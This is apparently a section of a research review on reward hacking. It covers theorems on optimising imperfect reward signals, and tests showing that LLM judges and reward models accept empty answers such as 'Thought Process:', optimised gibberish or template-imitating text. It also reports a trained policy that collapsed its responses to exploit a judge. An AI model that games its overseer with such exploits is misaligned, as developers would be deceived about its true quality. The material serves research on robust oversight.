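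## Mathematical results on optimising an imperfect score

Gleave and Greenblatt disagreed about how quickly a policy would find new errors in its overseer. Mathematics can't settle that, but it can show how true quality changes when the errors are known and the strength of optimisation is fixed. The result depends mostly on how rare the errors are and which answers they affect.

### One bad answer in a thousand

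Suppose the true quality of a model's honest answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the overseer scores each of these answers correctly. One output in 1,000 is a phrase with a true quality of 0, but the overseer gives it 1.1, more than any honest answer can get. A developer who checked the overseer on 300 random outputs would probably find nothing wrong.

Under best-of-n sampling, the developer gets an honest answer only if none of the n samples is the exploit. The chance of that is 0.999ⁿ, and the best of n honest answers has an average quality of n/(n+1). The expected true quality is therefore

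$$0.999^n \times \frac{n}{n+1}$$

| n | Chance that the exploit wins | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Upper bound on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.06 | 0.37 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.10 | 0.00 | 8.2 |

True quality peaks at 0.94 with 31 samples, then collapses. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice the drop in quality.

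The collapse happens because extra samples eventually add little to the quality of the best honest answer but keep raising the chance of drawing an exploit. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 improves the best honest answer by less than 0.01. Removing the ceiling on quality helps only a little. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if quality follows a normal distribution, no way of choosing among n samples can gain more than √(2 log n) standard deviations on average. That limit rises from 3.0 at n = 100 to 4.3 at n = 10,000. Over the same range, the chance of drawing a one-in-a-million exploit rises about a hundredfold.

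The last column of the table limits how far best-of-n has moved the model's outputs from where they started, in nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). Researchers had commonly treated the formula behind it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

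Here π₀ is the starting model and π⁽ⁿ⁾ is the same model after best-of-n selection. The bound is close to the true value when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice among its n samples. It is loose when one winning output appears repeatedly. In the example, a model that always wrote the worthless phrase would be log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from its starting point. Best-of-n can't move the model further than that, although the bound continues to grow with n.

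*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the point where true quality starts to fall the hacking threshold. Its main theorem says that under best-of-n, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, which is too general, as a counterexample shows. Suppose true quality is 1 for the lower-scoring half of answers, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 from there to the 99.99th percentile, and 0 above that. Average true quality is then 0.51 at n = 1, 0.10 at n = 10, 0.90 at n = 1,000 and almost 0 at n = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds if true quality, plotted against the proxy score, changes direction at most once. An overseer with several exploits of different rarity may not meet that condition, so a developer who has seen quality fall and recover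 can't assume that a larger search is safe.

### What a KL penalty does to a rare exploit

Reinforcement learning usually controls the search with a KL penalty instead of a choice of n. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) for the overseer's score and β for the strength of the penalty. The training objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

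At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Each additional β of score makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

Now suppose that all honest answers get the same score and an exploit gets Δ more. If the exploit starts with probability p, its odds against all the honest answers together are p/(1−p) × e^(Δ/β). It becomes the more likely outcome when

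$$\Delta > \beta \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The threshold grows only logarithmically as the exploit's initial probability falls. It is about 6.9β for an exploit that starts at 1 in 1,000 and about 20.7β for one that starts at 1 in a billion, so an exploit that is a million times rarer needs only three times the advantage.

The switch is also fairly abrupt. The one-in-1,000 exploit makes up 13% of the optimal policy's answers when its advantage is 5β, and 89% when it is 9β. A developer who weakens the penalty slightly to get a little more improvement could cross most of that range in one step.

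When the honest answers again differ in quality, the optimal policy's average true quality rises and then falls as β decreases, similar to the pattern under best-of-n. With the exploit still scored at 1.1, the average is 0.80 at β = 0.2, 0.88 at β = 0.1, 0.83 at β = 0.05 and 0.12 at β = 0.02.

A bounded score gives developers some control. If honest answers get 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1, no exploit can have an advantage above 0.3, and an exploit with an initial probability of 1 in 1,000 can't dominate unless β is below about 0.043. But a penalty strong enough to suppress every exploit with an initial probability of one in a billion also suppresses equally rare insights.

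### Errors with no upper limit

Some overseers have no maximum score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies whether a KL penalty can prevent reward hacking in this case. It models the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the overseer's error, and shows that whether the penalty works depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases.

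An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose that chance is 1/x³. Errors above a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ answers. A policy that makes them occur once in 100,000 answers raises the average score by at least 10 points, since 10⁻⁵ times a million is 10. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.0003 nats, because 99,999 answers in 100,000 are unchanged. If the error is instead *light-tailed*, with the chance that it exceeds x shrinking like e⁻ˣ, the same change to the policy produces a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

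Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score is heavy-tailed, raising the threshold can produce a policy that reaches any target score within any KL limit, however small. If the true reward is light-tailed and the limit is small, the policy can't improve the true reward much, because it stays close to the starting model. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The result doesn't assume anything about how errors relate to quality.

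They also prove a reassuring result for light-tailed errors. If the true reward is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, the error is independent of it, and the combined score has a continuous distribution, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without bound. The highest-scoring answers owe part of their score to error, but they are still very good.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real overseers violate it. They give an example in which the overseer is right on average at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the overseer makes random errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on answers of middling quality (between −1 and 1). Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors, so selecting for higher and higher scores yields answers no better than average. The worthless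 phrase has a similar effect. The overseer's error on it is only 1.1, so the error distribution has a very light tail, but all of the error falls on a worthless output.

This matters for adversarial brittleness because a search for high scores would do much less harm if the overseer's errors were spread evenly across good and bad answers. The argument holds only if the errors are large enough to make bad answers score higher than good ones.

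Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and had the larger one score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one plot for the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one in 1% of answers would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03, so a KL penalty would strongly discourage a policy from using it.

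These tests didn't measure the error separately from the true reward, and no search could cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. But if the tails are light, heavy-tailed error can't explain why experimenters have seen true quality fall during optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality depend on each other, but they acknowledge that other reward models may have heavier tails.

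### Accurate on average

Developers often judge an overseer by its average error on ordinary answers. The overseer that overrates the worthless phrase looks excellent by that measure, because it is exactly right on 999 answers in 1,000 and has a root-mean-square error of 0.035 points.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculated how much harm an average like this can hide. They measured harm as *regret*, the shortfall in true reward compared with some good policy. Best-of-n sampling makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the starting model. So if the overseer's mean squared error on the starting model's answers is ε², its mean squared error on the selected answers is at most nε², and its root-mean-square error is at most √n·ε. For the worthless phrase, that last limit reaches 1.1 points, the full size of the overseer's mistake, at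 n = 1,000.

Huang and colleagues' bound on regret has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as √n·ε. They also constructed cases in which regret grows at about that rate, so a better proof couldn't remove the second part. With the best choice of n, the guaranteed regret shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3, so making the overseer eight times as accurate reduces it by a factor of four.

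Some regret is unavoidable whatever method the developer uses. Suppose the starting model writes a good answer only once in 10,000 attempts. An overseer can be wrong by a full point on every good answer and still have a root-mean-square error of 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that any method relying on an overseer this accurate will, in some case of this kind, lose at least a quarter of a point. Fluri and colleagues formulate reward hacking in terms of distribution shift in a related 2024 paper, cited by Khalaf and colleagues and subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret".

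A different penalty could more strongly discourage outputs that were originally rare. Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, which depends on how many times more likely the policy has made each answer, while the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that number. If a policy always writes a single output that had a starting probability of 1 in a billion, the KL divergence is 20.7 and the chi-squared divergence is about 500 million. In their framework, the chi-squared penalty achieves the best possible rate of regret, while the KL penalty can fail to do so whatever the value of β.

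All of these are worst-case results. They assume that the overseer's errors could be where they would do the most damage, which average accuracy can't rule out. They don't establish whether a particular reward model's errors are there. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of error may make the bounds too pessimistic.

### Whether any imperfect proxy is safe

A designer might hope to find a proxy that leaves things out but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out to determine when this is possible. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the average under the proxy. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

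$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, the functions are hackable, because the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, they are unhackable, as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms. The proxy sometimes gives the same score to sets that the owner values differently, but it never gives a higher score to a set that the owner values less.

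That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to its owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, scores only 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to its owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can be unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose actions with some probability) only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

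The proof relies on average reward being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. In the space of these frequencies, each reward function increases fastest in one direction. If a and b are the unit vectors in these directions for the true reward and the proxy, a small move along b − a changes the proxy in proportion to 1 − a·b and the true reward in proportion to a·b − 1. Unless the directions are identical, a·b is less than 1, so the proxy rises and the true reward falls. Such a move always exists because stochastic policies can adjust their frequencies by tiny amounts in every available direction.

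Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones. If the policies are limited to a finite list, a useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this last result. If the policies' frequencies all lie on a single line, any non-trivial reward function ranks them in one order or the reverse, so no imperfect but safe proxy exists. The same paper proves a broader theorem that includes the impossibility theorem as a special case and also covers agents that plan with a learned simulator of their environment. For those agents, even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that a useful, safe simulator exists.

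The definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even by a millionth of a point and even if training would hardly ever find them. Skalse and colleagues mention an agent that happens to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The proxy would rank that agent below one that washes dishes well, and this pair would make the proxy hackable, though nobody would worry about it.

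The theorem therefore gives little specific support to the brittleness explanation. It applies equally to an overseer that a search can easily fool, an almost perfectly robust one, and a checklist with one item missing. Other theory concerns specification gaps in particular. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang prove that an agent optimising a limited set of measures necessarily puts too little effort into whatever they omit.

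### From the optimum to a training run

Skalse and colleagues state that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they make no assumptions about the path training takes. Kwa and colleagues likewise point out that their catastrophic policies are one family among many that score well, and that the outcome depends on training dynamics.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy using the policy's own samples. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the direction of the update as

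$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, τ is one complete attempt at the task, p_θ(τ) is the probability that the current policy makes that attempt, and R(τ) is that attempt's score. Training estimates this average from a batch of attempts. An exploit that doesn't appear in the batch contributes nothing to the estimate, however highly the overseer would have scored it. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, by contrast, gives weight to every possible answer, including those that no training run will sample.

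A one-in-a-billion exploit, for instance, can dominate the KL optimum even though half a million samples from the starting model would almost certainly miss it. Whether training reaches it gradually depends on how the overseer scores partial versions. Suppose the exploit combines three features, such as a specific opening phrase, a fake citation and an unusual layout, and each appears independently in one answer in 1,000. If the overseer gives a little undeserved credit for each feature, training will soon encounter all three separately and make them common, which will make the combination common too. If it gives undeserved credit only when all three appear together, nothing draws the policy toward the combination, and training will probably never find it. With a weak enough penalty, the exploit dominates the KL optimum for both overseers, but training is likely to find it only with the first.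 Distinguishing the two overseers requires knowing how they score partial versions, which none of these theorems describes.

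## Tests of fixed reward models and judges on inputs chosen to mislead them

The theorems show how much damage an overseer's errors could do, but not which errors real overseers make. Researchers can look for those errors without training a policy. They keep the overseer fixed, give it answers that deserve no credit, and measure the share it credits anyway, called the *false-positive rate*.

### Ten empty answers

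*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from a training run that went wrong. The policy, a small open language model called Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and returned YES or NO, for a reward of 1 or 0. During the run, the policy's responses shrank to under 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply despite a KL penalty.

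Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases its entire response was "Thought Process:", and most of the others were some version of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

To see whether other judges had the same weakness, they picked ten empty responses: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in four languages. They submitted each one as the complete answer to every question in five datasets and tested a dozen judges, two of which they had retrained. The table gives the average false-positive rate over the ten responses for some of the judges they had not retrained.

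| Judge | Mixed subjects | General reasoning | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | High-school mathematics (MATH) | Olympiad problems (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |

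These are overseer errors rather than specification gaps, because the five judges in the table were instructed to return NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, and a blank space is clearly incomplete.

o1 and Claude 4 were rarely fooled on the mixed subjects, but Claude 4 did far worse on the harder mathematics. The averages also understate its worst case: it accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH questions. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of GSM8K questions. The exact wording isn't critical, since "Let's do this step by step." was still accepted half the time.

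A developer would not have learned much of this from the judges' ordinary accuracy. All five scored between 92.5% and 95.7% on VerifyBench, a benchmark of real responses with human labels, but their average false-positive rates on misleading inputs across the five datasets ranged from 6.0% for o1 to 80.6% for LLaMA3-70B. A judge that is accurate on ordinary responses but often accepts misleading ones is adversarially brittle. General-Verifier, a specialised judge that Zhao and colleagues also tested, was inaccurate on ordinary responses too. It accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH questions and got only 67.7% of the ordinary VerifyBench cases right.

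The danger of a given false-positive rate depends on how much reward honest answers get. If a policy solves 60% of its questions and the judge accepts a blank space 1% of the time, switching to blank spaces lowers its reward. But Claude 4 accepted a blank space on 56.2% of olympiad problems, so a policy that solves only 5% of them would get about eleven times as much reward from blank spaces as from trying. A judge can therefore be safe to train against on easy questions but unsafe on hard ones.

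### Larger judges, reasoning and votes

Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false-positive rate but was useless as a judge, because its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with GPT-4o's barely more often than chance. The false-positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, where agreement with GPT-4o was also high, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

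Zhao and colleagues guess that the largest models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, making little use of the response. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this. As a partial check, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 54.0% to zero on AIME, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning.

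If that were the whole explanation, judges would make fewer of these errors on problems they can't solve. Qwen2.5-72B's rate does fall from school arithmetic to olympiad problems, but LLaMA3-70B's rises slightly and Claude 4's rises a lot, so something else probably contributes to those two models' errors.

Zhao and colleagues had four open judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, and took the majority verdict from five runs. The results were mixed. Qwen2.5-72B's error rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on mixed subjects but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. LLaMA3-8B's error rate on MATH halved to 42.5%, which is still far too high for a judge that assigns rewards.

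Voting can backfire because it reduces a judge's occasional mistakes but makes its consistent ones more frequent. If a judge wrongly accepts a response 20% of the time, a majority of five independent tries will accept it only 6% of the time. But if the judge wrongly accepts it 80% of the time, the majority will accept it 94% of the time. Polling different judges also helps less than their number suggests. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), cites work by Kohli in which nine frontier judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

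The proprietary judges in the table are well over a year old. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tried the same ten responses on some newer open models, but no proprietary ones, and counted a judge as fooled on a question if any of the ten worked. On MATH, Qwen3-30B was fooled on 82.9% of questions and Llama-3.3-70B on 68.0%, so the weakness persisted in a newer generation of open models. These figures can't show whether newer judges are better or worse than the older ones, because an any-of-ten count is always at least as high as an average over the ten.

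Results are more encouraging for checking academic citations. In *HALLMARK* (2026), language models caught 91.7% to 100% of the adversarial fakes, while three of them, including GPT-5.1, caught only 66% to 73% of 90 fakes that a language model had generated. The adversarial fakes were easier to catch, which is the opposite of brittleness. But fakes made to look deceptive aren't necessarily the ones that a search for a particular checker's weaknesses would find.

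### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

A reward model gives a score instead of a verdict, so testing it requires something to compare the score with. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used answers written by GPT-5 for comparison. It tested two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models.

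Zhang and colleagues had a second language model produce the gibberish. A fixed substitution replaced each of its tokens with another, which turned readable answers into nonsense. One version of the substitution decoded the tokens with a different model's vocabulary, and the other shuffled the vocabulary at random. The reward model scored the nonsense, and reinforcement learning adjusted the second model to raise the score. After training on 10,000 prompts, the researchers collected eight outputs for each of 100 new prompts.

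| Text | Average score, Llama-based | Share beating GPT-5 | Average score, Qwen-based | Share beating GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish found by search, different vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish found by search, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

One prompt was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning output repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of text in several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

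In the most important row, for random tokens, both reward models correctly gave low scores to nonsense, so random strings, like random noise in images, would not have revealed the errors. Kwa and colleagues' modest search had found no errors worth exploiting, but Zhang and colleagues searched much harder, on different reward models, and found errors larger than the difference in score between random tokens and a GPT-5 answer.

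Their search could also improve gradually. With the shuffled vocabulary, the writer's output averaged −18 before training and beat GPT-5 about 1% of the time, and its score then rose to 43.8. But cutting the outputs short removed most of the reward. In the version with a different vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about 7 on average, and the full 2,048 tokens scored over 30.

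*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test of this kind, found that persuasion worked much less well than imitating the format of the judge's prompt. It targeted leaderboards judged by GPT-4, which developers often used to advertise new models in 2024. The submitted "model" ignored the question and always gave the same answer. Answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. An answer that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt template won 86.5% after the leaderboard's adjustment for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best real model had 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best had 8.96. GPT-4 apparently treated part of the answer as part of the template. This was an overseer error rather than tampering, because the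 real template was unchanged.

### From a fixed test to a training run

None of these rates is the probability that a policy will exploit the overseer. Nearly all the error rates in the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey come from fixed sets of outputs, but a policy's outputs change as it trains.

Ordinary training might never reach the gibberish. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their substitution let the writer produce nonsense by writing normal sentences. An ordinary policy would have to produce the nonsense directly. Suppose it initially gave each token of the gibberish a probability of 1 in 1,000, on average. A full output of 2,048 tokens would then have a log probability of about -14,000 nats. By the formula for the KL optimum, the gibberish's 26-point advantage over a GPT-5 answer would outweigh the penalty only if β were below about 0.002. Repetitive text becomes more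 predictable as it goes on, so the real threshold could be higher. Ordinary training could reach "Thought process:" more easily, because it is only a few tokens long and language models often begin an answer that way without any reward for it.

The collapsed run is more informative than the rates measured after it because the policy found "Thought process:" by itself. This shows that training could reach the error for that phrase, policy and judge. The later tests showed that other judges accept the phrase too, but not that other policies would find it, or that any policy would find the Japanese word for "Solution". Zhao and colleagues also show a run that didn't collapse.

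Fixed tests can also make an overseer look more robust than it is. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, presumably because the strong models' mistakes were more convincing. They also cite a process reward model that withstood gradient attacks but that a policy still learned to exploit during training.

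### New strings against a retrained judge

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix the weakness by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 160,000 graded responses plus 20,000 that they had cut off after the first sentence and labelled NO. None of the ten test responses was among the 20,000 additions. The trained model's average false-positive rate was 0.0% on four of the datasets and 0.7% on the fifth.

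The truncated responses account for only part of the drop. Qwen2.5-7B had an average rate of 12.6% before any retraining. An earlier judge, which other researchers had trained from the same model on the 160,000 responses alone, had a rate of 1.1%. Adding the truncated responses to the training data lowered that to 0.1%.

A judge that rejects everything has a low false-positive rate but is useless. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check the work of AI agents. On one type of task, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs came close to this extreme, accepting none of the attacks and only 23.0% of the valid solutions. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge avoids this problem, with 94.5% accuracy on VerifyBench.

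The retrained judge does less well on new strings. Li and colleagues collected short pieces of text that general-purpose judges were themselves likely to write where the answer should go, and kept those that the judges wrongly accepted. Many were ordinary. Qwen3-30B, for example, accepted the single word "Okay," on 85% of the MATH questions they tried. Almost none of the original ten strings had worked on the retrained judge, but it accepted at least one of the new strings on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset. Part of that increase comes from having many more strings to try. But Li and colleagues had found these strings by searching other models, so a search aimed at the retrained judge might succeed more often. In a more realistic test, they appended the strings to an otherwise complete wrong solution, and the retrained judge accepted none.

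In Li and colleagues' test, at least one of the original ten strings fooled Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, on 0.01% of MATH questions, while at least one of the new strings fooled it on 99.4%. Zhao and colleagues had measured an average of 23.4% for the same ten strings. The two results probably differ because the teams prompted the judge differently, so even the rate for known inputs depends on the prompt as well as the judge. Many of the new strings contained fragments of chat formatting, which a developer can filter out. On a separate set of strings, this kind of filtering cut Omni-Judge's rate from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3-30B's only from 98.3% to 94.5%.

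## Training experiments that measure the true score

Researchers can test whether a policy will exploit an overseer by training the policy against that overseer. They then score the same outputs with a better measure that is not used in training.

### Summaries that people liked less

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used human judgment as the better measure. Hired labellers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. The team then trained several policies against the reward model with different KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

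Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

This would have been hard to predict from the reward model's ordinary accuracy. The largest version agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between summaries of news articles, a kind of text it hadn't trained on, and labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%. The optimisation test used an earlier version, so these figures don't describe exactly the same overseer. The reward model did have a known bias toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

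This pattern also occurs without a learned overseer. Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries by ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts words shared with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the reward models, and at a much lower level, because the formula leaves out parts of what makes a summary good.

### A reward model in place of the labellers

Collecting enough human labels to plot quality against optimisation in detail costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement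 learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

The design isolates overseer error. The gold model's scores are the standard by definition, so a fall in them can't come from something the standard omits. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because real labels can also differ from what people want.

They describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling the fitted curve is

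$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The starting model scores 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold score. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both constants vary with the method and the proxy.

To see the shape of the best-of-n curve, take α = 1 and β = 0.25 (values chosen for illustration).

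| n (approximate) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. A developer with this proxy would get the same gold score from 6 samples as from 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

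The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly afterwards. Its peak is very sensitive to β. If α/β is 3, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and if β is 10% lower, at about 106. (The formula can't be right very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.)

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in score, so a KL limit that suits one method is a poor guide to the right limit for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against KL divergence.

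Larger proxies had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More training data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Using four times as much new data helped, but training on the same data four times did not.

The KL penalty acted much like stopping training earlier. At any given distance from the starting model, penalised and unpenalised policies had about the same gold score, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

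### What kind of error the curves reveal

The fall in the gold score is evidence about where the proxy makes errors. Gao and colleagues show that if those errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would have risen more slowly but not fallen. They think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, which is consistent with adversarial brittleness.

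A smooth average can't show whether the proxy was slightly wrong about many unusual answers or badly wrong about a few. Individual examples are messier than the average. One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and with n = 30,000, it picked one about a pothole that damages passing vehicles. All three answers are fluent English, unlike the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues later found with a much stronger search.

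The gold model gave the pothole 0.55, so it wrongly preferred that to the sponge.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Gleave guessed that direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, only hides the problem of reward-model errors, and he wanted someone to test this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports his guess. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimisation.

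Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the proxy learns from M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats from the starting model. The average gain in true reward is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

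where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 extra nats.

They tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons, by varying it from 600 to 300,000 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, although for the smallest proxy log M itself fitted almost as well. If the square-root law holds, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a developer who had used 1,000 would need a trillion.

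That looks like Gleave's fear that the demand for labels might grow exponentially. But the law covers comparisons collected in advance, regardless of what the policy would later write, while Greenblatt's argument concerned fresh ratings of the policy's latest answers. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers instead of training a policy.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much fresh labels would raise the gold score. If developers split a distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd log k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, so it doesn't account for Gleave's worry that later errors would be harder to correct.

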